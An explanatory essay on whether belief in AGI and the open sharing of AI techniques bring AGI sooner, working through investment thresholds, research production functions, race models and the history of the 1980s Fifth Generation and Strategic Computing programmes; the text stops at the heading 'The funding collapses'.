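# Whether belief in AGI and the sharing of ideas speed up its development

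## What would it mean for belief or shared ideas to speed up AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers, investors and campaigners disagree about when it will arrive and whether what they say affects the date. One common claim is that persuading people that AGI is valuable and achievable attracts money, talent and research, which brings it sooner. Another is that publishing techniques and results speeds up development because developers can build on each other's work. Both claims matter for decisions such as whether a scientist should publish a result or a worried expert should warn the public.

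The founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a disputed case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has warned for some twenty years that building powerful AI would end in disaster, and wants an international treaty to stop the work. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to a 2025 New York Times profile that DT Next ran in India as *DoomsdAI*. If Altman is right, a campaigner against AGI helped to start one of the companies most intent on building it. Whether that brought AGI any closer also depends on what other people would have done if OpenAI's founders had not started the company.

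### AGI, timelines and the inputs to progress

Definitions of AGI vary so much that switching between them can change a forecast by more than many of the effects in dispute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. They discuss a large survey of AI researchers that used a stricter standard, machines that outperform humans at every task, for which the median forecast was 2047. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. A claim that some event "sped up AGI by two years" therefore makes sense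 only if the dates with and without the event refer to the same definition of AGI.

In this field, a timeline is the expected date of AGI, and a shorter timeline means an earlier date. Acceleration is how much earlier AGI arrives because of some act than it would have otherwise. The two are easy to confuse, but a timeline can shorten without any acceleration. The survey's estimate of 2047 was thirteen years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before. This change of opinion may only mean that researchers had learned more about when AGI would arrive, and not that it would arrive any sooner.

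Progress in AI depends on a handful of inputs. Computing power, or "compute", performs the arithmetic by which a system learns and later answers questions. The system learns from data, such as text, images and records of people solving problems. Techniques, which include algorithms, training recipes and code, determine how much ability a developer gets from the same compute and data. Skilled people invent the techniques and run the training. Money pays for the chips, the data and the salaries.

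Belief is not on this list because it acts only through the inputs, mainly by moving money and people, whereas a shared technique is already an input. The claim that belief speeds up AGI therefore depends on more causal steps than the claim that sharing ideas does, and several of those steps can fail. For example, belief may persuade investors to spend more on chips, but if the factories have no spare capacity, the money will raise the price of chips before it raises the number produced.

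### Belief in value and belief in feasibility

Belief in value is the belief that AGI would bring great profit, power or benefit. Belief in feasibility is the belief that someone can build it by known or foreseeable means within a planning horizon, the years an investor or government plans for. Neither belief alone attracts much funding. Instant freight from Shanghai to Rotterdam would be worth a fortune, but no one funds it because no one knows how to begin. No one funds a bridge between two uninhabited rocks either, though any competent firm could build one.

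A funder who looks only at the expected return will spend at most the value of AGI multiplied by the chance that the project produces it. If the funder thinks AGI would be worth $10 trillion but gives a project one chance in ten million of producing it, the limit is $1 million. If the estimated chance rises to one in a thousand and the value stays the same, the limit becomes $10 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why a person who already thinks AGI would be enormously valuable may change behaviour sharply on hearing that it is possible, but hardly at all on hearing again how valuable it would be.

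In the years before OpenAI, few people seem to have believed AGI was feasible, or at least few would admit it. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) quotes an interview in which Altman recalled that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and said people were afraid to talk to someone who wanted to start an AGI effort. Founders have some reason to exaggerate how isolated they were at the start, but *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had already described how this kind of silence can arise. Serious academics avoid a topic that attracts cranks because working on it would make them look flaky too, so the topic loses the ablest researchers and their sponsors. Where that is the obstacle, even a few respected converts may have a large effect, because they make it safer for others to follow.

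### What people can spread

Belief is one of four things people can pass to each other here, and each leaves the recipient with a different amount of work to do.

Spreading belief in AGI means persuading others that it is worth having, possible, or both. A forecast adds a date or a probability, and the date matters to investors. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar received in forty years is worth about 2 cents today, and a dollar received in ten years is worth about 39 cents. A funder who comes to expect AGI in ten years instead of forty should value the same payoff about seventeen times as highly. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people act on it in ways that help make it true. Sarma and colleagues count this feedback among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

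A demonstration is public evidence that something works, without the details of how it was done. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb. Once one country has shown that a bomb is possible, others are more likely to try to build one and to succeed. A technique is the knowledge of how to do something. A company that lets the public try a new model has given a demonstration. If it also publishes the training recipe, it has shared a technique, and a competitor can skip much of the trial and error.

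The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, has published a simpler division into technical information (research papers, data, source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines). A demonstration doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its content is technical but its main effect may be on rivals' strategy. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about source code, science and data, so a developer can be open in the first sense by showing what its system can do without revealing the method.

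Openness, unless qualified, means the prompt public release of techniques, code, data or model weights. Weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Diffusion is the wider spread of models, code, data and techniques from one developer to others. Openness speeds diffusion, but so do staff who change jobs and competitors who reverse-engineer products.

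### Acceleration is a comparison

Suppose that a group of believers opens an AGI laboratory in 2015, and that without them a similar group would have opened one in 2017. The believers may have brought AGI forward by less than two years, because the later group would have had faster and cheaper chips and could have read everything that universities and other companies published in the meantime. The later group might also have benefited from an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or other inputs that lets progress catch up quickly after a delay. If it made up twenty of the twenty-four months, the believers brought AGI forward by four months.

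The speedup could also be more than two years, because a laboratory whose early results alarm larger companies into competing could bring AGI forward by more than its own head start. A laboratory's opening date alone is therefore weak evidence of how much it sped up AGI.

No one can observe what would have happened without the believers, so any estimate of how much they sped up AGI has to average over several guesses. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that others would have done the work instead, delaying AGI by four months, and a one-in-four chance that nobody would have dared to for years, delaying it by thirty-six months. The expected acceleration is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 36 = 12 months, and nine of those months come from the less likely case. Two historians could agree on every recorded fact about a laboratory and still give estimates of its effect that differ several times over, because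 they disagree about how replaceable its founders were.

The credit due to each cause also need not add up to the total acceleration. If a laboratory needed both an investor and a persuasive writer to exist, removing either would remove the laboratory, so each can claim credit for all of the acceleration. If there were two writers and either would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing. Altman's word "critical" suggests that Yudkowsky was necessary to the decision, but we can't infer from it whether the decision changed the date of AGI. Most published forecasts help little here because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

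### Information hazards

Bostrom's 2011 paper supplies the standard vocabulary for cases in which spreading the truth might do harm. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term does not cover false alarms or bad advice, though these can also do harm.

Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, the nearest equivalents are a model's weights and its exact training code. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For a well-prepared team, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough guidance. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent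 idea that is already in print. Bostrom reasons that a person looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of possibilities to search, and that pointing them to the promising ones saves much of the work. A developer looking for the next advance in AI faces a similar search, with thousands of published papers and little indication of which methods will still work at a larger scale.

So "it was already public" is a weaker defence than it sounds. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. If a technological leader can never keep rivals more than about one generation behind, inventing faster does not lengthen its lead, and both sides reach the more dangerous technology sooner.

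Bostrom catalogued these hazards without trying to measure how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. His catalogue is also about harm, which is a separate question from whether AGI arrives sooner. If a published technique brought AGI forward by a year, someone who fears AGI would consider it an information hazard, while someone who expects AGI to cure diseases would consider it a public service.

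### The two claims and the case against them

The strongest form of the claim about belief is that AGI requires very large bets long before it earns anything, and only people who think it both valuable and near will make them. On this view, each convert brings money or skill, and the results win further converts. Even warnings can draw people in, because calling a technology dangerous enough to end the world implies that it is powerful and possible. Oliver Habryka, who led the team behind LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, came to this view from inside the AI-risk movement. Habryka wrote, in messages the team published in 2023 as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, that the movement had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". Habryka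 gave no figure for this effect and was quite uncertain whether the world would be better without those companies. Habryka also considered another explanation for the prominence of worried people in AI research, which is that the movement may have attracted clever people who were open to strange ideas. If so, some of them might have gone into AI anyway.

*How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a March 2026 piece by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that people who warned that AGI was close wanted to slow the field down, but instead gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Marcus also doubts that current language models are close to AGI. On that view, the warnings enriched the companies, but it is less clear that they sped up AGI, since the money may have gone to systems that won't lead to it.

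Sharing ideas could speed up AGI because any number of developers can use a published technique at once, and none of them has to spend months rediscovering it. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. The same email called sharing the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, so openness can attract people as well as spread techniques. Openness may also discourage competitors. In an October 2022 email that Willison also quotes, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a small language model that people could run on their own computers, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Altman's hope doesn't prove that releases have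 this effect, but it shows that more sharing need not mean more competitors.

Both claims conflict with the view that technical and commercial conditions set the date. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because each invention becomes possible only after certain others and is then too profitable to ignore. Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In such cases the rediscovery delay, the time others would need to find an unpublished idea, was close to zero, so neither secrecy nor enthusiasm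 could have changed the date by much. For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and two colleagues work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there and "help accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can hasten AGI by joining a company, then its date is not fixed, even if its arrival is. The essay accepts this, saying that bans and other barriers can delay a technology but cannot prevent it. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply from October 2025, rejects the determinism outright and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, looks at the effects of believing that AGI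 is inevitable. Its report *The AGI Mythology* describes how talk of AGI lends the race a "veneer of inevitability", on the reasoning that if one company does not get there, another will. Developers who accept that reasoning have little cause to slow their own work.

The examples of simultaneous discovery also come from problems that at least two people were already working on because they thought a solution was possible and worth pursuing. They are therefore little help in estimating how long an invention takes when almost nobody believes in it. The two-year gap between sufficient computing power and GPT-4 has the same limitation, because OpenAI already existed and its founders had spent years persuading people to pay for large models. Without them, the gap might have been three years or ten, and the two sides disagree about how much longer it would have been.

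## How does belief in AGI bring its arrival forward, and by how much?

Belief changes the date of AGI only by changing what people do. When people come to think AGI is likelier or closer than they had supposed, they expect a higher return on pursuing it, so investors spend more and researchers change jobs. The extra money and people produce more research, which brings the date forward. Nobody has good measurements for most of these steps, but simple arithmetic shows which numbers matter a great deal and which hardly matter.

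### How a small change in probability can release money

An investor should spend no more than the payoff multiplied by the chance of success, so every project has a break-even chance below which it is not worth funding. If a laboratory needs $1 billion and would return $100 billion to its investors by building AGI, the break-even chance is 1 percent. An investor who puts the chance at 0.8 percent expects $800 million back and refuses. If an argument or a new result raises that estimate to 1.2 percent, the expected return becomes $1.2 billion and the investor should accept, so a change of 0.4 percentage points releases $1 billion. An investor who already put the chance at 30 percent would invest anyway, though a rise to 40 percent might change the amount.

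Expecting AGI sooner lowers the chance of success an investor needs to break even. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that chance is 6.7 percent for a payoff in twenty years and 4.2 percent for a payoff in fifteen. An investor who gives the project a 5 percent chance of success would therefore refuse to fund it if they expected the payoff in twenty years but agree if they expected it in fifteen, without becoming any more confident that AGI is possible.

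Investors also seldom fund a project all at once. Suppose that $10 million of experiments would reveal whether the $1 billion project has a 10 percent chance of success or none, and ignore the delay. A good result would be worth $9 billion, the expected $10 billion return minus the $1 billion cost. The experiments are then worth funding if the chance of a good result is just over one in a thousand, which implies a chance of AGI of about one in nine thousand. An investor far too sceptical to fund the whole project might therefore still fund the experiments.

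But most investors are nowhere near the threshold for investing. If a thousand investors had probability estimates spread evenly from zero to 10 percent, and investing broke even at 5 percent, an argument that added a tenth of a percentage point to every estimate would persuade ten more to invest. If nearly all of them started close to zero, it might persuade none. A small rise in a low probability has a large effect only when the stakes are high enough, or the first step cheap enough, to bring the break-even probability close to many investors' estimates.

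### Careers, respectability and fear of rivals

Money is an inefficient way to get more researchers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built by the research group Epoch AI, includes a rough estimate that 10 percent more research spending brings only about 3.5 percent more research labour. Presumably some of the rest goes on higher pay for people who would have done the work anyway. Belief in AGI can add researchers without raising pay by changing what people want to work on, as when a physicist moves into AI because AGI now looks possible. The effect may be slow, since a student who changes subject at twenty needs years of training. It is also smaller if the recruits leave work that was already helping AGI along, such as chip design.

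Where AGI carries a stigma, a single convert can lead many others to work on it. Suppose that one of ten researchers will work on AGI whatever the others do, a second will join once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up working on it. If the second researcher also waits for two colleagues, nobody follows the first, and the field has one member instead of ten, although private opinions are almost identical in both cases. Nobody has measured such thresholds among AI researchers, though Altman's account of 2014 suggests that some had them.

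A company that fears a rival will build AGI has a reason to spend on it even if it expects no profit from AGI itself. A company worth $1 trillion that sees a 2 percent chance of a competitor's AGI wiping out half its value faces an expected loss of $10 billion. It could sensibly pay up to $5 billion for a project that halved that risk. Its rival may then see a new threat and make the same calculation, so a belief that only one company held at first can raise spending at both.

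*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. Each team has a skill drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precaution between zero and one. A team's score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, runs from 0, when nobody minds who wins, to 1, when losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

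The teams settle at a point where none would gain by changing its precautions alone. With two teams, full enmity and μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. The risk rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own skill and to 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. When all skills are known, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own skill, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too. With five teams, the risk is 60 percent even when no team knows any skills, and 67 percent in both of the other cases.

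Public information can be safer than private information. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own skill and 67 percent when they know everyone's. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that level of ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

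These percentages measure the risk of disaster, not when AGI arrives, because the model doesn't include time and teams can't increase their skill. The model does support part of the argument, that teams who fear losing give up precautions to finish first. If precautions take time, giving them up brings AGI forward, but the model doesn't show whether by days or by years.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

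Sociologists have studied this kind of feedback since 1948, when *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) described an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton defined such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. In another of his examples, which is closer to an AI race, two nations convinced that war is inevitable answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones until their stockpiles of arms help to bring the war about.

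Merton noted that a rumor of insolvency can make a bank fail, but predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be partly self-fulfilling, because how soon people find out whether a method works, and how soon they build AGI if it does, depends on how much effort they make. A claim that AGI is possible can't be self-fulfilling, since enthusiasm won't make a hopeless method work.

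Forecasters are hard to grade when their forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 without any special effort, but a confident forecast of 2035 attracts enough money to bring it about in 2035. The forecaster will look right, although AGI was not on course to arrive that early when the forecast was made. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, a forecast of imminent AGI could lead governments to block it.

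The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that "promises are converted into requirements". Its three cases are a research project at the Dutch chemical company AKZO, the growth of a community around membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. In AI, a laboratory director might tell a funder that machines will do useful research within five years. The funder turns that into milestones, the laboratory hires people to meet them, and a competitor's board asks why its own company has no such plan. By then, abandoning the goal would mean lost money and jobs, even if some of the people involved no longer believe in it.

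Vague promises can also delay a technology. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* found that open-ended promises influenced policy debates in two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery. But companies hesitated to invest because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want, so each waited for another to act first. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that vagueness has helped AGI, because nobody can check a promise about the distant future and a broad promise appeals to many kinds of investor. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that enthusiasts can redefine the goal after a disappointment, and that fear of missing out makes investors act faster. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements.

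The two accounts may describe different decisions. A venture capitalist can buy a share in a laboratory without knowing what AGI will be used for, but an engineer designing a product needs to know what the product must do. Money invested on a vague promise is also more likely to go to projects with little bearing on AGI, so it should count for less in the later steps.

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, which may speed up development, while pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or encourage complacency, which may slow it down. They think this influence can sometimes be useful, because a shared forecast can help companies plan together, as Moore's law did for chipmakers. They don't estimate the size of the effect, and they are right to say only that forecasts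 may change the pace of development.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be related. Investment is a good example. Sarma's group rates it among the more robust signals about timelines, but as evidence of what the industry believes. The economist Jessica Wachter draws a similar inference in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*. She works backwards from what companies invest to the productivity gains that would justify it, while allowing that the companies could be mistaken. Either inference is reasonable on its own, but if a forecast persuaded companies to invest, their investment is not independent evidence that the forecast was right.

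### From spending to research output

Growth economists relate research spending to progress with what they call a research production function. *GATE* uses a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ)

Here A measures the state of the technology, such as how much useful computation a dollar buys, and R is the amount spent on research each year. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally below one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and funders choose the best projects first. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by about 41 percent, since the square root of two is about 1.41.

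The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is positive, each discovery makes the next one easier. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which economists call "fishing out".

*GATE* assumes that doubling spending on hardware or software research speeds up progress by only about 10 percent (λ = 0.14). It starts from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of human labour on Stockfish, a chess program, because by far the best data came from there. It then multiplies this by 0.35, the rate at which extra money turns into extra labour. A chess program is weak evidence about AGI, and for hardware the paper allows anything from 0.0625 to 1. But if 0.4 and 0.35 are roughly right, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 32 percent, about three times as much as doubling the money. A change in what talented people want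 to work on could therefore matter more than a change in what investors will fund.

### How far the date moves

If AGI arrives when A reaches a fixed level, the production function implies that it arrives once the yearly values of R^λ add up to a fixed total. The exponent φ affects the size of that total, but not how much a given budget adds to the sum each year. The acceleration is therefore how much sooner a larger budget reaches the same total.

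If spending would otherwise stay flat, permanently multiplying it by m produces m^λ times as much progress each year, so a wait of T years shrinks to T ÷ m^λ years. If AGI is twenty years away and λ is 0.5, spending 10 percent more cuts the wait to 20 ÷ 1.049, or 19.07 years, a reduction of about eleven months.

The answer is very different if spending is already growing exponentially at a rate g. Multiplying every year's budget by m is then the same as moving the whole budget schedule earlier by ln(m)/g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if spending doubles every year, doubling every budget means spending next year's budget this year, so the date moves about a year earlier. A 10 percent increase moves it by ln(1.1) ÷ ln(2) = 0.14 years, or about seven weeks. The exponent λ doesn't affect the result, because diminishing returns apply equally to both schedules.

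This shortcut works when most of the research still lies ahead. If AGI is close, the extra money has less time to speed up research, and a better approximation for small increases is (ln(m)/g) × (1 − e^(−λgT)). The table gives the results for a permanent 10 percent increase.

| Path of spending | Years to AGI without the increase | λ | AGI arrives sooner by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10 | 0.5 | 7 weeks |
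| Doubles every year | 10 | 0.14 | 4 weeks |
| Doubles every year | 3 | 0.5 | 5 weeks |
| Doubles every year | 3 | 0.14 | 2 weeks |
| Flat | 20 | 0.5 | 11 months |
| Flat | 20 | 0.14 | 3 months |

Ten percent of a field's budget is a lot for one person to influence. If spending were doubling every year, a book or a speech that permanently raised it by 0.1 percent would bring AGI forward by about half a day. Only a net increase counts, so money that one laboratory wins from another's investors doesn't change the total.

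The rows with growing spending also assume that investors raise their budgets every year whatever the results. If spending instead grows because better AI earns more revenue or does more of the research itself, faster progress brings the next increase sooner. Spending 10 percent more at every stage of progress then shortens the whole remaining wait by the same proportion as when spending is flat. With AGI ten years off and λ at 0.5, it would arrive five and a half months sooner, rather than seven weeks. Actual budgets probably grow partly with time and partly with results, which would put the gain somewhere between those two figures.

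### Early and late persuasion

While spending is flat or tiny, a persuader can speed up AGI most by getting spending to grow. If AGI is twenty years off with flat spending and λ at 0.5, persuading investors to double spending every year from now on cuts the wait to six years. Starting that boom one year earlier brings AGI forward by about ten months, many times the effect of adding 10 percent to a boom already under way. The most useful thing to know when estimating the influence of AGI's early advocates is probably whether they changed the date the boom began.

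Early persuasion is also cheaper. Raising the field's spending by 10 percent costs $1 million a year when the field spends $10 million, and $10 billion a year when it spends $100 billion. Either increase brings AGI forward by about seven weeks, as long as the 10 percent increase lasts and the field keeps growing at the same rate. But the early advocate has to raise every later budget as well as the first, perhaps by founding an organisation that keeps growing or by training people who go on to train others.

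If the extra money lasts for only one year, the gain is much smaller. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, spending doubles every year and λ is 0.5. Spending 10 percent more in the first year alone brings AGI forward by about sixteen hours, because the budgets of later years are so much larger. The same percentage in the tenth year brings it forward by about fifteen days, but costs 512 times as much. Each extra dollar therefore has about twenty-three times as much effect in the first year as in the tenth, but neither gain is close to seven weeks. So someone who claims that an early donation sped AGI up by months has to show that it changed what other people did afterwards.

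Late in a boom, persuading more people that AGI is feasible does less to speed its arrival, because most of the investors who could be convinced already are, spending is rising anyway, and little time remains for extra research to accumulate. Late converts may still matter if they control something that money can't quickly buy, such as government permission to build power plants.

### Chips, power and overhang

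The estimates so far leave out the time it takes to turn money into computing power for research. According to *GATE*, a new chip factory takes between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and it depends on specialised equipment whose makers can't expand quickly either. A data centre also needs electricity, so a developer can't use new chips until it has a power connection for them.

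To represent this, *GATE* assumes that the cost of adding computing power rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, with an exponent (χ) above two that sets how steeply it rises. If the exponent is three and the world is already adding 50 percent to its stock of chips over the period the formula uses to measure expansion, spending 10 percent more buys only about 7 percent more new chips. If 7 percent is the increase that matters for research, the seven weeks fall to five. *GATE* also assumes that a computing stock loses about 30 percent of its value each year as chips fail or become obsolete, so only about a sixth of a one-off purchase made during a period of temporary enthusiasm is left after five years.

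Overhang also reduces the effect of belief, because chips may keep improving while nobody is trying to build AGI. *GATE* puts the initial improvement in computation per dollar at 27.5 percent a year. Suppose AGI requires a training run of a certain size and a laboratory doubles its spending on such runs every year. If the laboratory starts three years late with the same initial budget, it reaches the required size only about two years and three months late, because each dollar buys more computation by then.

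Better algorithms can make up more of the delay. The studies *GATE* relies on found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every nine to sixteen months. If it halved every year, with or without the late laboratory's help, the three-year delay would shrink to about fifteen months. A late starter could catch up further by beginning with a bigger budget, which investors might provide once cheaper computing had made the project look easier.

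The same reasoning applies to people who start early. An early boom uses up cheap computing power that others would have used later. Progress may slow once that reserve is gone, which would erase part of the head start before AGI arrives. How much is lost depends on whether chips and algorithms would have improved as fast without the boom. Chips for video games would have improved anyway, but this is less likely for algorithms that only AGI laboratories had a reason to look for.

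### Comparing the estimate with GATE

*GATE* puts the chain from expected value to AGI into a single model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of the world's work, which raises output, and the planner can invest some of the increase in more AI. Much like the investor in the earlier example, the planner spends on AI because of what it will be worth later.

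Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. They explain that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's shorter account of the model, notes that this investment comes before AI produces much of value, because the planner anticipates the returns. Both accounts present the results as qualitative, not as forecasts.

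An optional part of the model roughly tests the effect of belief. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50 percent chance that automation would stall after 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it could reach all of them. They also reduced the planner's perceived return on research, to imitate companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Together, these changes cut initial AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. The lower return on research had barely mattered on its own, so most of the fall came from doubt about full automation. Conversely, raising the planner's confidence in full automation from 50 percent to certainty increases spending by about 60 percent.

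If spending doubles every year, a permanent 60 percent increase in it would bring AGI forward by about eight months, according to the ln(m)/g formula. With AGI ten years away and λ at 0.14, the gain falls to five months. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the doubt in that experiment, because the planner rules out the pessimistic possibility once automation passes 30 percent and then spends as if it had never doubted. Removing that doubt is also a much bigger change of mind than any single argument is likely to produce across the whole economy.

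*GATE* leaves out several ways belief might matter more. One planner makes every decision, so no company fears a rival, and nobody hides an interest in AGI to protect a career. The planner learns only from how many tasks AI has automated so far, so a speech or a forecast can't change its beliefs. The model also assumes that full automation is possible with enough computing power, so optimism about feasibility is always correct in the end. It therefore can't represent a boom in which investors spend trillions on a method that never leads to AGI.

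How much more investment persuasion could bring depends partly on why investors spend less than in the model. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that investment in computing power would have to rise about fiftyfold to exceed 10 percent of world output. Persuasion could have released a great deal of money if investors were holding back because they doubted that AGI was possible, but would have released much less if they expected regulation, heavy taxes or competitors to take the profits. Potlogea and Ho consider these explanations, along with conformism and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways investors can see, and conclude that they can't identify the main cause.

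## When has belief in intelligent machines brought money, and did progress follow?

Governments and companies have funded work on intelligent machines several times since the 1950s, sometimes backing methods that never worked. Their budgets and results help test whether belief leads to spending and then to progress. The relevant questions in each case are whether people believed before they had results, whether money followed, and whether the promised capability arrived.

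### Japan's Fifth Generation and its rivals

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Users would give the machine facts and rules in a form of Prolog, a programming language for logic, and many processors working together would deduce the answers. According to Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the planners wanted software that would "ferret out what the user wanted and then do it".

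The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times what a workstation of the day could do. They had much less evidence that faster deduction would make a machine intelligent. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, already did useful work in narrow fields, but nobody had used them to build a machine with common sense.

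Japan's record in steel, cars and consumer electronics made the project credible abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan might take over the computer industry. That October DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, published its own plan, *Strategic Computing*. Its test projects were a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots and a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups.

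DARPA had a practical reason to want adaptable machines. In a recent conflict, an automated radar had lost track of four aircraft that approached together and then split up in four directions. Engineers back home took several days to write new software and fly it to the radars. DARPA expected its programme to cost about $600 million in the first five years and wrote, "we believe that the goals are achievable".

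Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked the plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, of which industry paid some £150 million. A group of American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. Japan spent $400 million, according to the 1992 *New York Times* story that Watkins reproduces, though other estimates are lower. By the *Times* figure, DARPA and Alvey together spent almost four times as much as Japan, though some of that money might have gone to computing research anyway.

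None of these programmes produced the intelligent machines their planners intended. Japan's engineers built five working parallel computers, but ordinary commercial machines soon outperformed them. When the project was ending in 1992, the government offered its software free to anyone, and the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, spoke of criticism "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". Alvey was supposed to strengthen British computing, but in 1990, as it ended, Fujitsu of Japan bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

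The money did produce other gains. Roland and Shiman credit the American programme with "some remarkable technological successes", and one planning tool from the period, DART, helped the US military move supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. The Japanese project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. These gains are weak evidence that the spending brought AGI closer, since later progress came mostly from neural networks, which learn from examples, rather than from hand-written rules.

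*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, attributes the mixed results to bottlenecks that money may not have been able to remove, because many of the goals were premature. A comparison of computing power supports this. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current era of AI in 2012, needed roughly 500 quadrillion arithmetic operations to train. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do about 2 billion a second at its peak, so training AlexNet on it would have taken about eight years.

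DARPA could have bought ten Crays and finished training AlexNet in ten months. But AlexNet also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers had gathered from the World Wide Web, which did not exist in 1985. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee created the web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing, the programme meant to produce intelligent machines, was spending huge sums on AI.

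### The funding collapses

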